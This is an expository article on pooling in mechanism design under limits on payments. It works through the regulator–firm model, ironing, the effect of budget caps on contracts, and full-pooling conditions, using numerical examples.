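# Pooling under limits on payments in mechanism design

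## What is pooling, and what do payments do in a mechanism?

Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, studies how a designer can write rules for people, called agents, who know things the designer does not. For example, a government buying a service does not know what the service costs its supplier, and a seller does not know how much a buyer would pay. The designer commits to the rules in advance, and the agents then act in their own interest. An agent's private information, such as a firm's cost, is called its type.

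Designers usually want different types to get different outcomes, such as more output from a low-cost supplier than from a high-cost one. To achieve this, the designer ordinarily offers several combinations of outcome and payment, arranged so that each type picks the one meant for it. Economists call this screening, or separation. In pooling, which many papers call bunching, a whole range of types gets the same outcome and the same payment. A designer who can pay and charge freely often has no reason to pool, but real designers face limits on payments, and under those limits the best mechanism often involves pooling.

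### A regulator and a firm

Suppose a regulator buys a quantity q of a good, such as kilometres of railway track, from a single firm. Each unit costs the firm θ. The firm knows θ, but the regulator knows only how likely each cost is. F(θ) is the probability that the cost is θ or less, and f(θ) is the density. The regulator pays the firm a transfer t, so the firm earns t − θq and the regulator gets S(q) − t, where S(q) is the value of q units to consumers. Each further unit adds less value than the last. *Financing Infrastructure under Budget Constraints* (Gautier and Mitra, 2003) studies this relationship, and the textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) starts from a version with two possible costs.

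Suppose the regulator offers 1.5 for one more unit. A firm with a cost of 1.2 accepts and a firm with a cost of 1.8 declines, so the regulator can tell them apart without inspecting their accounts. Both would decline a price of 1 and accept a price of 2. Payments can sort firms this way because, at any quantity, a low-cost firm needs less money than a high-cost firm to make one more unit. This is called the single-crossing (or Spence-Mirrlees) property.

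By the revelation principle, the regulator gains nothing from a more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of bargaining. It can restrict itself to a direct mechanism, in which the firm reports a cost and the regulator has committed to a quantity q(θ) and a transfer t(θ) for each report θ. For any other procedure, the regulator can work out the result a firm of cost θ would end up with and assign it to the report θ. A firm that lies then gets a result it could have had in the original procedure but passed over, so it gains nothing by lying. The firm need not actually report its cost. Guesnerie and Laffont (1984), in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*, show that a truthful direct mechanism is equivalent to a posted schedule of payments for quantities, from which the firm chooses.

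A direct mechanism must meet two conditions. Incentive compatibility requires that no type gains by pretending to be another. The participation constraint requires that every type does at least as well by participating as by staying out, which here means a profit of at least zero.

### What incentive compatibility requires

Take two possible costs, θ and a higher one θ′, and write U(θ) = t(θ) − θq(θ) for the profit of a firm that reports truthfully. If the low-cost firm claims to have cost θ′, it receives t(θ′) and produces q(θ′), but at its own lower cost. Its profit is then U(θ′) plus a saving of θ′ − θ on every unit. Truth-telling must pay at least as well:

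U(θ) ≥ U(θ′) + (θ′ − θ) q(θ′).

The high-cost firm must not gain from the opposite lie, which would cost it an extra θ′ − θ on every unit of the larger order:

U(θ′) ≥ U(θ) − (θ′ − θ) q(θ).

Put together, the two conditions trap the difference in profits between two bounds:

(θ′ − θ) q(θ′) ≤ U(θ) − U(θ′) ≤ (θ′ − θ) q(θ).

Two things follow. First, the outer terms give q(θ′) ≤ q(θ), so quantity must be weakly decreasing in cost. This holds whatever the regulator is trying to achieve. Second, dividing by θ′ − θ and letting the two costs approach each other shows that profit falls with cost at the rate q(θ). Adding up these small steps from θ to the highest possible cost θ̄ gives

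U(θ) = U(θ̄) + ∫ q(τ) dτ, with τ running from θ to θ̄.

The regulator sets U(θ̄) to zero, since a higher value would add to every type's profit. The remaining profit is the information rent, which the firm keeps because the regulator cannot see its cost. A low-cost firm's rent depends on how much the regulator would buy from every higher-cost firm, because the low-cost firm could pretend to be any of them. Conversely, Laffont and Martimort show that any decreasing quantity schedule, paired with the transfers this formula implies, is incentive compatible.

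The transfer is cost plus rent, t(θ) = θq(θ) + ∫ q(τ) dτ. Once the regulator chooses the quantities, the payments are determined, so any restriction on payments also restricts quantities. If two types produce different amounts, the one that produces more must receive a larger transfer. Pooling avoids the need for different transfers. Offering every type the same contract satisfies incentive compatibility trivially, since no type can gain by misreporting, and the only remaining requirement is that the highest-cost firm accept the contract.

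### The Baron and Myerson benchmark

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, asked which mechanism is best for the regulator when nothing limits the transfers. The answer comes from weighing one more unit bought from type θ. The regulator meets this type with density f(θ) and gains S′(q) − θ on the unit. But the unit also raises the rent of every firm with a cost below θ, and those firms have total probability F(θ). At the optimum the gain and the extra rent are equal, f(θ)(S′(q) − θ) = F(θ), or

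S′(q) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ).

The right-hand side is the virtual cost, which is the true cost plus a correction for the rents that buying from this type creates. If the regulator could see θ, it would buy until S′(q) = θ. Under private information, only the lowest-cost firm produces that efficient amount, because no firm has a lower cost and F is therefore zero there. Every other type produces less. For a buyer with a private value v, the same reasoning gives a virtual value, v − (1 − F)/f, where the correction is the inverse of the hazard rate.

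The formula is for a regulator that puts no weight on the firm's profit. Baron and Myerson allowed for some weight. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, write the objective as consumer surplus plus α times the firm's rent, with α between 0 and 1. The correction then shrinks to (1 − α)F/f. It is zero at α = 1, where the regulator values a pound of rent as much as a pound of consumer surplus.

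For example, let S(q) = 2√q, so that S′(q) = 1/√q, and let θ be uniform on the interval from 1 to 2. Then F(θ) = θ − 1 and f(θ) = 1, so the virtual cost is 2θ − 1 and the optimal quantity is q(θ) = 1/(2θ − 1)². Integrating q from θ to 2 gives a rent of 1/(2(2θ − 1)) − 1/6.

| Cost θ | Quantity if the regulator knew θ | Optimal quantity | Rent | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
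| 1.25 | 0.640 | 0.444 | 0.167 | 0.722 |
| 1.5 | 0.444 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.458 |
| 1.75 | 0.327 | 0.160 | 0.033 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.222 |

Every cost has its own quantity and transfer, so separation is complete. The lowest-cost firm receives the largest transfer, 4/3, which is six times the smallest. The regulator could implement the scheme by posting the schedule T(q) = √q + q/2 − 1/6 for quantities between 1/9 and 1 and letting the firm choose a quantity.

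The regulator's expected payoff is ½ ln 3, about 0.549. If it knew the firm's cost, it would get ln 2, about 0.693. The best single contract for all types is a quantity of 1/4 for a payment of 1/2, which every firm accepts and yields exactly 0.5. Screening therefore yields about 10% more than pooling in this example, and with unlimited transfers the regulator has no reason to pool.

All of this depends on a commitment not to renegotiate. Once the firm has revealed a cost of 2, both sides could gain by raising the order from 0.111 to the efficient 0.25. Laffont and Martimort point out that if low-cost firms expect this renegotiation, they have more reason to claim high costs and they stop reporting truthfully.

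### Ironing, and pooling with unlimited money

The formula S′(q) = θ + F/f solves the regulator's problem only if the virtual cost, θ + F/f, rises with the true cost θ, so that the quantity falls as cost rises. The uniform distribution and many other familiar distributions satisfy this condition, but it can fail when some intermediate cost is rare.

Suppose there are three possible costs, 1, 1.5 and 2, with probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%. The correction is then the probability of all lower-cost types, divided by the type's own probability, times the gap between neighbouring costs. The virtual costs are 1, 3.75 and 2.61. The middle type has the highest virtual cost because it is rare, while every unit the regulator orders from it adds to the rent of the much more common low-cost type. With S(q) = 2√q, the formula gives quantities of 1, 0.07 and 0.15. No transfers can support these quantities,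 because the firm with cost 1.5 would produce less than the firm with cost 2.

The regulator does best by giving the two expensive types the same contract. It replaces their separate virtual costs with the probability-weighted average, 2.82, a procedure economists call ironing. Both types then produce about 0.13.

With a continuum of types, the formula's quantity can be drawn as a curve against cost. The curve should fall throughout, but it may fall to a dip, rise to a hump and then fall again. Ironing replaces the part around the dip and hump with a horizontal line, so that quantity never rises with cost, and all the types along that line are pooled. Guesnerie and Laffont proved that the optimum always follows the original curve except on a finite number of flat stretches, and they showed how to find the height of each. Along an interior flat stretch, some types produce more than the formula's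 quantity and others less. At the right height, the marginal gains and losses sum to zero when weighted by how common each type is. With a single hump, raising the line from the bottom of the dip to the top of the hump moves this sum steadily from positive to negative, so exactly one height works. With two humps, the designer first tries to flatten each separately, and uses one long flat stretch across both if the higher-cost stretch would otherwise be above the lower-cost one.

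Roger Myerson devised a version of ironing for auctions that works on the virtual values themselves. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) sets it out in steps that apply equally to virtual costs. The first step is to rank the types by percentile, from lowest to highest, and plot the running total of their virtual values. If the virtual values rise throughout, this plot curves upwards everywhere. Where it bulges the other way, the next step is to stretch a string tightly underneath it. The slope of the string is the ironed virtual value, and wherever the string is straight, the slope is constant and the types are pooled. In a posted payment schedule, the same pooling appears as a kink, where firms with many different costs all choose the same quantity.

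In some problems the curve slopes the wrong way over its whole length, and ironing flattens all of it. Guesnerie and Laffont give the example of a worker-managed firm that maximises income per worker. A planner would like to send more labour to a more productive firm. But each new worker takes an average share of the firm's income and adds only a marginal product. The gap between the two widens with productivity, so a more productive firm needs more compensation to take someone on. Incentive compatibility therefore allows only assignments of labour that do not rise with productivity. The planner assigns every firm the same number of workers, which is the number it would choose with no information. Similarly, *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) shows that if a firm knows demand better than its regulator does and its marginal cost falls with output, the best policy is a single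 price that does not respond to demand.

The second old source of pooling is an agent whose incentive to exaggerate changes direction. In the running case the firm only ever wants to overstate its cost. Tracy Lewis and David Sappington (1989) considered a firm whose fixed cost is high when its unit cost is low, as with an expensive plant that is cheap to run. Such a firm has reason to overstate its unit cost, to earn more per unit, but also to understate it, to claim a larger fixed cost. Economists call these countervailing incentives. To limit rents, the regulator wants to cut the output of types below some intermediate cost and raise the output of types above it. But output must fall with cost, so the regulator pools the types in the middle. As Laffont and Martimort report, Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare later traced this pooling to the assumed shape of the fixed-cost function. With a convex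 function, the regulator can separate all types even with countervailing incentives.

### Kinds of limit on payments

Neither of these sources involves a shortage of money. The limits below restrict payments, and each can interfere with separation even where the virtual cost is well behaved.

- A budget cap is an upper limit T̄ on the transfer the designer may pay, as when a government gives an agency a fixed sum to spend, which is the situation Gautier and Mitra have in mind.
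- A no-subsidy rule lets money flow from the firm to the regulator but never the other way, so that the firm has to live on its sales.
- A no-deficit constraint applies to a group of agents and requires that together they never receive more than they pay in.
- Exact budget balance requires that the payments among the agents sum to zero, so that no surplus can leave the group either.
- Payments are wasted when an agent bears them and nobody receives them, as with queues or deliberate delays, and the designer then maximises the residual surplus, which is the agents' total value from the allocation minus those payments.
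- Payments are forbidden when the designer cannot use transfers at all and controls only the outcome itself, such as the price a firm may charge.
- Limited liability is an upper limit on what an agent can be made to pay or lose.

Several of these limits on payments are common in practice. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou, 2025) says that European state-aid rules, trade disputes and tight public budgets may prevent a regulator from subsidising a firm. Armstrong and Sappington note that some regulators have no access to public funds, so the firm must cover its costs from its customers. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) analyses the Baron and Myerson problem under that restriction. According to Hartline and Roughgarden, monetary payments are often unwelcome or technically infeasible in computer networks, but the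 system can still slow a user's traffic or demand a useless computation, and these work as wasted payments.

The limits also affect different parts of the payment schedule. A budget cap first affects the firms with the lowest costs, because they receive the largest transfers, while limited liability matters most for types that would otherwise lose money.

A limit can also apply ex post, to the transfer for every possible type, or ex ante, only to the average transfer. In the numerical case the average transfer is about 0.55, so a regulator whose spending must not exceed 1 on average can use the optimal schedule unchanged. If no single transfer may exceed 1, the regulator cannot use that schedule, because it pays more than 1 to every firm with a cost below about 1.11.

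The same distinction applies to the firm. Suppose the firm signs before it learns its own cost, cares only about its expected profit, and can be held to the contract afterwards. Laffont and Martimort show that the regulator can then in effect sell the project to the firm. With the numbers above, the regulator charges a fixed fee of ln 2, about 0.69, and pays the firm the full consumer value 2√q of whatever it produces. The firm chooses the efficient quantity at every cost and breaks even on average, and the regulator does as well as if it could see θ. But a firm whose cost turns out to be 2 loses about 0.19. If the law doesn't allow that loss, or the firm doesn't have the money to cover it, the regulator can't use this contract.

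## Why does a cap on payments put efficient firms on one contract?

Suppose the regulator in the numerical example has only 0.5 to spend. Under the optimal schedule, it would pay more than that to every firm with a cost below about 1.45, including 4/3 to a firm with a cost of 1. If the regulator kept all the quantities and cut the larger payments to 0.5, the lowest-cost firm would receive 0.5 for an order that costs it 1 to fill. That firm would do better to claim a cost of 1.45, because the regulator would pay it the same 0.5 and order only 0.28 units. Every other firm with a cost below 1.45 would make the same claim.

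If two contracts pay the same but require different quantities, every firm prefers the one with the smaller quantity, whatever its cost. So the regulator can have only one contract that pays the full fund.

The same reasoning applies to small differences between types. A firm with cost θ that reports a slightly higher cost changes its payment at the rate t′(θ) and its production cost at the rate θq′(θ). If the two rates differed, the firm could gain by shading its report in one direction or the other. Incentive compatibility therefore requires

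t′(θ) = θq′(θ).

The transfer equals the cap for all the firms with the lowest costs, so t′ is zero for them and q′ must be zero as well.

### The best schedule under a cap

Gautier and Mitra worked out the best schedule for a regulator that can pay no firm more than a fixed sum T̄. Their example was Britain's Strategic Rail Authority, through which the government planned in 2000 to spend about £30 billion on the railways over ten years. The cap matters only if T̄ is below the largest transfer in the Baron and Myerson schedule.

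When the fund is smaller, the optimal schedule has a cut-off cost, θ̃. All firms below the cut-off produce the same quantity and receive the whole fund. Firms above it choose different contracts, with quantity and payment falling as cost rises. Every type produces less than it would without the cap. A smaller fund raises the cut-off and lowers all the quantities. If the fund is below a critical size, the regulator offers every type a single contract for T̄/θ̄ units, which lets the highest-cost firm just break even. The journal version, *Regulating a monopolist with limited funds* (Gautier and Mitra, 2006), has the same properties. *Maximal Procurement under a Budget* (Immorlica, Wu and Lucier, 2024) also finds pooling of low-cost types when the fund has no other use.

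Above the cut-off, the regulator buys until

S′(q) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ) + Ψ(θ̃)/f(θ), where Ψ(θ̃) = F(θ̃)²/(θ̃f(θ̃) − F(θ̃)).

The first two terms on the right are the virtual cost from the Baron and Myerson benchmark. The third comes from the cap.

### Where the extra term comes from

Gautier and Mitra derive the formula with optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a curve rather than a single number. They give each type a multiplier μ(θ), which is roughly what the regulator would gain if it could pay that type slightly more than the cap. The multiplier is zero for types paid less than the cap. Ψ(θ) is the sum of the multipliers of all types with costs up to θ.

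Now consider one more unit bought from type θ. As in the benchmark, the expected gain is f(θ)(S′(q) − θ). Against this there are three costs:

- The unit raises the rent of every lower-cost firm, which costs the regulator F(θ).
- Those higher rents require higher transfers, and some of the firms concerned are already at the cap. This adds Ψ(θ).
- The payment to type θ itself must rise by θ. If that type is at the cap too, this adds θμ(θ).

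At the optimum the gain equals the sum of the costs:

f(θ)(S′(q) − θ) = F(θ) + Ψ(θ) + θμ(θ).

Above the cut-off, μ is zero, so Ψ stays at Ψ(θ̃). Dividing by f(θ) gives the formula for the separated firms.

At the cut-off, the conditions on the two sides differ only by the term θ̃μ(θ̃). If that term were positive, S′(q) would be higher just below the cut-off than just above it. Firms just below would then produce less than firms with higher costs, which incentive compatibility rules out. So μ(θ̃) must be zero, and the quantity does not jump.

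It remains to find Ψ. Below the cut-off all firms produce the same quantity, so S′(q) is a constant, c, and the condition becomes

c f(θ) = θf(θ) + F(θ) + Ψ(θ) + θμ(θ).

Since μ is the rate at which Ψ grows, the right-hand side is the derivative of θ(F(θ) + Ψ(θ)). Adding up from the lowest cost gives cF(θ) = θ(F(θ) + Ψ(θ)), or Ψ(θ) = (c/θ − 1)F(θ). The slope of this expression is μ, which must be zero at the cut-off, so c = θ̃²f(θ̃)/(θ̃f(θ̃) − F(θ̃)). Substituting c back in gives the expression for Ψ(θ̃) above. The cut-off itself follows from the requirement that the firm there receive exactly the fund:

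T̄ = θ̃q(θ̃) + ∫ q(τ) dτ, with τ running from θ̃ to θ̄.

Ψ(θ̃) is also the rate at which the regulator's expected payoff rises with the fund, because a larger fund relaxes the cap for all the pooled types.

The solution is valid only if its quantities fall with cost. To guarantee this, Gautier and Mitra assume that θ(1 + L′(θ)) ≥ 2L(θ), where L is F/f. This is stronger than the usual condition that virtual cost rises with true cost, but it holds for any density that never rises with cost, such as the uniform. If quantities would otherwise rise with cost among the separated firms, the regulator has to iron that part of the schedule as well.

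### The example with a smaller fund

With costs uniform between 1 and 2, Ψ(θ̃) is simply (θ̃ − 1)². The firms below the cut-off each produce 1/θ̃⁴, and a firm above it produces 1/(2(θ − θ̃) + θ̃²)². The cut-off solves

T̄ = 1/θ̃³ + ½[1/θ̃² − 1/(θ̃² − 2θ̃ + 4)].

For a fund of 0.5 this gives a cut-off of about 1.37, so 37% of types share one contract, for 0.287 units.

| Cost θ | Quantity, no cap | Transfer, no cap | Quantity, fund of 0.5 | Transfer, fund of 0.5 |
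|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.333 | 0.287 | 0.500 |
| 1.25 | 0.444 | 0.722 | 0.287 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.458 | 0.220 | 0.404 |
| 1.75 | 0.160 | 0.313 | 0.144 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

The lowest-cost firm loses over 70% of its order, while the highest-cost firm loses about 8%. The multiplier μ shows the same imbalance, falling from 0.87 at a cost of 1 to zero at the cut-off.

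The regulator loses much less than these cuts might suggest, because very low costs are only part of the range. The table below compares the optimal schedule with the best single contract for several fund sizes.

| Fund | Cut-off | Share of types pooled | Pooled quantity | Regulator's payoff | Payoff from the best single contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 1 | 0% | none | 0.549 | 0.500 |
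| 1 | 1.10 | 10% | 0.684 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 37% | 0.287 | 0.522 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 67% | 0.129 | 0.459 | 0.457 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 100% | 0.063 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A fund of 0.5 is less than half of what the uncapped schedule requires, yet it reduces the regulator's payoff by only about 5%. The gain from screening falls by more than half, from 0.049 to 0.022. At a fund of 0.25, a third of types still have their own contracts, but the regulator gains almost nothing by offering them. Full pooling starts at a fund of 1/8. At that point Ψ is 1, so a small addition to the fund raises the regulator's payoff, net of the money spent, by the full amount added.

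### Why the regulator also buys less from inefficient firms

Firms above the cut-off receive less than the cap, so the regulator could leave their contracts unchanged. With a fund of 0.5, it would then offer all firms with costs below 1.45 a single contract for 0.278 units. This is feasible, but it pools 45% of types instead of 37%.

The regulator can do slightly better by ordering less from the inefficient firms. Each unit it no longer buys from a firm with a cost of 1.75 lowers the rent of every firm with a lower cost. The firms at the cap still receive 0.5, but less of it is rent, so the regulator can ask them to produce 0.287 units instead of 0.278. Firms with costs between 1.37 and 1.45 now need a payment of less than 0.5, so the regulator can give them contracts of their own. The regulator also loses almost nothing from the first small cut, because the last unit in the Baron and Myerson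 schedule is worth only what it costs the regulator.

In this example the improvement is tiny, from 0.5216 to 0.5224. With a fund of 0.25 the effect on pooling is much larger, since keeping the old quantities would pool 91% of types instead of 67%, but redesigning the schedule still raises the regulator's payoff by only about 0.3%. So a regulator that cuts off the top of the old schedule does nearly as well as one that redesigns all of it, at least with these costs and this value function.

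In the example, the first unit is always worth buying because S′(0) is infinite. Gautier and Mitra also consider a good whose first unit has a finite value. The regulator may then buy nothing from the firms with the highest costs, and a cap lowers the cost above which it buys nothing. A shortage of funds can therefore reduce both the size of the infrastructure and the chance that it gets built.

### When there are only two possible costs

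Levaggi (1999), in *Optimal procurement contracts under a binding budget constraint*, found that a purchaser with a fixed budget either pools or bargains with the supplier. In Axel Gautier's earlier paper, *Regulation under Financial Constraints* (2004), the firm's cost is either θ₁ or a higher θ₂, and v₁ is the probability of the low cost. The regulator pools the two types only if θ₁ is greater than v₁θ₂ and its fund is below a critical level. If θ₁ is not greater than v₁θ₂, it offers two contracts however small the fund is.

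The condition comes from the two ways the regulator can reduce the low-cost firm's transfer. That transfer is θ₁q₁ + (θ₂ − θ₁)q₂, the firm's production cost plus its rent. Ordering one unit less from the low-cost firm saves θ₁, while ordering one unit less from the high-cost firm saves the cost difference, θ₂ − θ₁. If the difference is small, the regulator has to save mainly by cutting the low-cost firm's order. As the fund shrinks, that order eventually falls to the level of the high-cost firm's. Gautier (2000), in *Regulation under Wealth Constraints*, similarly states that pooling becomes possible when the gap between the two costs is not too big.

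For example, let the costs be 1 and 1.5, equally likely, with S(q) = 2√q as before. Without a cap the two firms produce 1 and 0.25, and the larger transfer is 1.125. With a fund of 0.5 they produce about 0.40 and 0.19, so the regulator still separates them. It pools them only when the fund is 1/6 or less. If the higher cost is 2 instead of 1.5, it never pools them.

This is consistent with the argument that only one contract can pay the full fund. With two types, the low-cost firm can be the only type on that contract, but with a continuum of types a whole range of firms reaches the cap, so some pooling is unavoidable.

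The two-type case suggests a qualification to the result on full pooling. The expression for Ψ(θ̃) makes sense only while θ̃f(θ̃) is greater than F(θ̃). If very high costs are rare enough that f(θ̄) is below 1/θ̄, this condition fails before the cut-off reaches the highest cost. The regulator then always gains by ordering less from the few costliest firms and more from everyone else, so it never pools all types, however small the fund. Under Gautier and Mitra's theorem, full pooling occurs below some critical fund in every case, but a density that falls steeply with cost can satisfy their regularity condition and still be an exception.

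Gautier uses the two-type model to suggest why governments in developing countries often pay contractors a fixed fee for a fixed job. The usual explanation is that they lack the administrative capacity to run contracts with stronger incentives. He argues that a government short of cash might choose the fixed fee even if it had that capacity, because it would rather spend its money on infrastructure than on incentives. This is possible in the model, but Gautier does not test it against actual contracts. He adds that competition among firms would lower the rents and let the same fund buy more, though the regulator could still pool.

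### A cap compared with a price on public money

Many models of regulation represent scarce public money by a cost of raising it rather than a limit on the transfer. In this approach, which Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole made standard, each pound paid to the firm costs society 1 + λ pounds, because the government raises it through taxes that discourage work or trade. Auriol and Picard (2004), in *Liberal Regulation*, report estimates of λ of around 0.3 for developed economies and a World Bank benchmark of 0.9 for developing ones. Armstrong and Sappington cite a suggestion by Laffont that λ may be well above 1 in less developed countries.

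A cost of this kind reduces quantities but doesn't by itself cause pooling. If the regulator in the example counts each unit of transfer as 1 + λ, it buys until S′(q) = (1 + λ)(θ + F/f), which divides every quantity by (1 + λ)². Each firm produces 59% of its former quantity when λ is 0.3 and 28% when λ is 0.9, but no two types produce the same amount. Laffont and Tirole's regulator also counts the firm's profit as part of social welfare, which changes the formula but not this conclusion. Auriol and Picard likewise find that, under the usual condition on the hazard rate, a firm that sells to consumers produces less when its own cost is higher.

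The example also shows why a capped regulator doesn't scale everything down. To reduce the largest transfer from 4/3 to 0.5 this way, it would have to act as if λ were about 0.63. Every firm would then produce 37.5% of its former quantity, and the regulator's payoff, counting money at face value, would be 0.467, less than the 0.500 it gets from a single contract. Scaling down cuts high-cost firms' orders by the same proportion as low-cost firms' orders, even though the fund was large enough to pay the high-cost firms in full.

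The choice between λ and a cap depends on whether money can move between projects. Auriol and Picard note that λ can be interpreted as the multiplier on the government's whole budget. A government with many projects can move money between them, so a pound has the same cost wherever it goes. Gautier and Mitra argue that a cap is the better model for an agency that cannot spend more than a fixed sum. A limit on average spending works like λ because it puts the same price on every type's transfer, so the regulator can still separate the types.

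In *Socially Optimal Procurement with Tight Budgets and Rationing* (2006), Anthon, Bogetoft and Thorsen studied a limit of this kind for a purchaser with many suppliers, such as a government that pays landowners for environmental goods. Suppliers have either low or high costs, and each must earn a minimum profit to take part, which acts as a fixed cost per contract. The purchaser has a budget that limits expected total spending, and may also ration contracts by lottery or first come, first served.

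With a very small budget, the purchaser offers contracts to only some of the low-cost suppliers. As the budget grows, the purchaser includes all of them, then increases their orders, and then offers contracts to some of the high-cost suppliers. It increases the orders of both types only after every supplier has a contract. When it buys from both types, it offers them different contracts.

In the third of these stages, low-cost suppliers produce more than they would if the purchaser could see their costs, which is the opposite of what happens under Gautier and Mitra's cap. In Anthon and colleagues' example, where half of the suppliers have costs twice as high as the others, a low-cost supplier produces 0.341 instead of 0.316, and a high-cost supplier produces 0.147 instead of 0.158. By ordering more from low-cost suppliers, the purchaser can use its budget while admitting fewer high-cost ones,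 each of whom would increase the rent that low-cost suppliers can demand. Anthon and colleagues also find that the cost of taxation has no direct effect on the contracts while the budget is tight, because the purchaser spends the whole budget, and so incurs the same tax cost, whichever contracts it chooses.

If an average limit preserves screening, why cap the payment on a single contract? *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats* (Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée, 2013) offers one reason. In its model, a legislature cannot observe what an agency's supplier produces, so it can only give the agency a fixed sum. The agency can divert whatever it doesn't spend to its own purposes, so the legislature sets the sum too low to fund the contracts the agency would choose if money were no constraint.

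A funder that can control which contracts an agency offers can do better. Thereze and Vaidya (2025), in *Delegated Contracting*, study an agency that knows how valuable a purchase is but is too willing to spend on it. Under a standard condition on the distribution of that value, the best policy is to cap the agency's expected spending and let it offer suppliers any menu of contracts within the cap. The agency and the funder both want to buy any given expected quantity as cheaply as possible, so the funder has no reason to interfere with how the agency screens suppliers. A limit on the size of each order, by contrast, could prevent every agency from using its preferred menu. Under the spending cap, agencies with less valuable purchases offer the menu they would have chosen anyway, while those with the most valuable purchases all offer the same menu, the largest the cap allows. The cap therefore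 pools some agencies, but every agency still separates its suppliers by cost.

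## When is one contract for everyone optimal, and does a larger budget help?

A larger fund shrinks the range of costs that share a contract under Gautier and Mitra's cap. Their regulator counts any money left in the fund as a gain. Immorlica and colleagues instead study a buyer with a fixed fund and no other use for the money. This buyer often does best by offering every type the same contract, and a larger fund may not change that.

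### A buyer with no other use for the money

The buyer wants as much output x as possible from one firm and can pay it at most T, whatever the firm's cost. For example, a donor may have pledged a sum to get a manufacturer to produce more vaccine during a shortage. The payment doesn't have to be money. A university can offer a researcher a chance of a title the researcher values at T. The chance can't exceed one, so the offer is worth at most T to the researcher, and the university gets no value from a title it doesn't award.

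In the main case the firm's cost is θΓ(x), where Γ is convex. Γ(x) can be read as the work needed to produce x, and θ as the firm's cost per unit of work. For instance, the regulator in the numerical example buys q units of work worth 2√q in total, so x is √q and Γ(x) is x². The only change from that example is that the regulator no longer subtracts the payment from its payoff.

If the buyer could see the firm's cost, it would pay every firm the whole fund and ask for the output that costs exactly T. With costs uniform between 1 and 2 and Γ(x) = x², expected output would be 0.83√T. When cost is private information, the buyer loses output because efficient firms keep a rent and because the buyer may hold back part of the fund from inefficient firms to reduce that rent. The buyer can't use the money it holds back, so saving it has no benefit in itself. A single contract pays every firm the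 full T for T/θ̄ units of work, which the highest-cost firm just accepts. In this example, it yields an output of 0.71√T.

### Why the most efficient types always share a contract

Suppose the buyer asks every firm with a cost up to θ to do one more unit of work. The buyer must pay the firm with cost θ an extra θ, and must give every lower-cost firm the same increase because those firms could claim that their cost is θ. This uses θ of the fund. The extra output is proportional to F(θ), the probability that the firm's cost is at most θ, so the extra output per unit of the fund is proportional to F(θ)/θ.

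The ratio F(θ)/θ is zero at the lowest cost, since F is zero there and θ is not. A special contract for the few most efficient firms would use up much of the fund and almost never yield anything. The buyer does better by extending the top contract to more types until F(θ)/θ reaches its peak. If the peak comes before the highest cost, the cut-off θ̂ satisfies f(θ̂)/F(θ̂) = 1/θ̂, the condition Immorlica and colleagues derive.

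Above the cut-off, the buyer can ask a narrow band of types to do more work. An extra unit of work for a band of width dθ raises the rent of every lower-cost firm by dθ, wherever the band lies. The gain is f(θ)dθ/Γ′(x), since each unit of work yields 1/Γ′(x) of output. The buyer sets this gain equal across all separated types:

Γ′(x(θ)) = f(θ)/λ,

where λ is the extra output that a slightly larger fund would bring. So the size of an order depends on how common the type is, and its cost matters only because output may not rise with cost. Where a more expensive type is also more common, the buyer would like to give it the larger order. Incentive compatibility rules that out, so the buyer irons the schedule and pools those types as well.

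### The test for complete pooling

The buyer offers everyone the same contract if F(θ)/θ is largest at the highest cost. Since F(θ̄) is 1, this means

F(θ) ≤ θ/θ̄ for every θ.

If the buyer starts from the single contract and asks firms with costs up to θ to do one more unit of work, this uses θ more of the fund. To stay within T, the buyer must cut every firm's work by θ/θ̄, because cutting everyone's work by one unit frees θ̄. Output changes in proportion to F(θ) − θ/θ̄, so the change helps only if the test fails at θ. Every schedule in which work falls with cost is a combination of such steps. Because Γ is convex, large steps are less productive than small ones, so no combination can help if no single small step does.

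Every uniform distribution passes. For costs uniform between a and b, F(θ) is (θ − a)/(b − a), and

θ/b − F(θ) = a(b − θ)/(b(b − a)),

which is never negative. With a uniform distribution no type is more common than another, so the buyer has no reason to give any of them a larger order. Distributions whose density rises with cost pass too. The test fails if f(θ̄) is below 1/θ̄, because F is then above θ/θ̄ just below the highest cost.

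The same condition appeared earlier as the exception to Gautier and Mitra's result that a small enough fund leads to full pooling. With two possible costs, it becomes v₁ ≤ θ₁/θ₂, which matches Gautier's condition for pooling except in the borderline case. They agree because a regulator with a tiny fund is in nearly the same position as this buyer. If the first units are valuable enough, the regulator hardly cares about the money it might save.

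### An example with two costs

Immorlica and colleagues illustrate the test with a firm whose cost is either x² or 2x². The lower cost has probability v, and the fund is 1. The firm produces x₁ if its cost is low and x₂ if its cost is high. The buyer pays the high-cost firm its cost, 2x₂². The low-cost firm could take that contract and keep x₂² as profit, so the buyer must pay it x₁² + x₂². Since this is the larger payment, the fund limits it, and the buyer maximises vx₁ + (1 − v)x₂ subject to x₁² + x₂² = 1.

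At the solution, x₁/x₂ = v/(1 − v). Incentive compatibility requires x₁ to be at least x₂, so the buyer separates the types only if v is above 1/2. Otherwise, a single contract is optimal. At v = 3/4, the low-cost firm produces 0.95 for the whole fund and the high-cost firm produces 0.32 for a payment of 0.2. Expected output is 0.79, about 12% more than under the best single contract, where both types produce 0.71.

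A fixed price per unit of output, paid until the fund runs out, does worse. Immorlica and colleagues prove that for any such price, another schedule leads some types to produce more and none to produce less. In this example with v = 3/4, the best price is √2 per unit, which yields an expected output of 0.62.

### Does a larger fund help?

A larger fund buys more output. With a cost of θx², doubling the fund raises every type's output by 41%. But it doesn't change which types share a contract, because the size of the fund appears in neither the test nor the condition for the cut-off. In the two-cost example with v = 3/4, the low-cost firm produces three times as much as the high-cost firm whatever the size of the fund.

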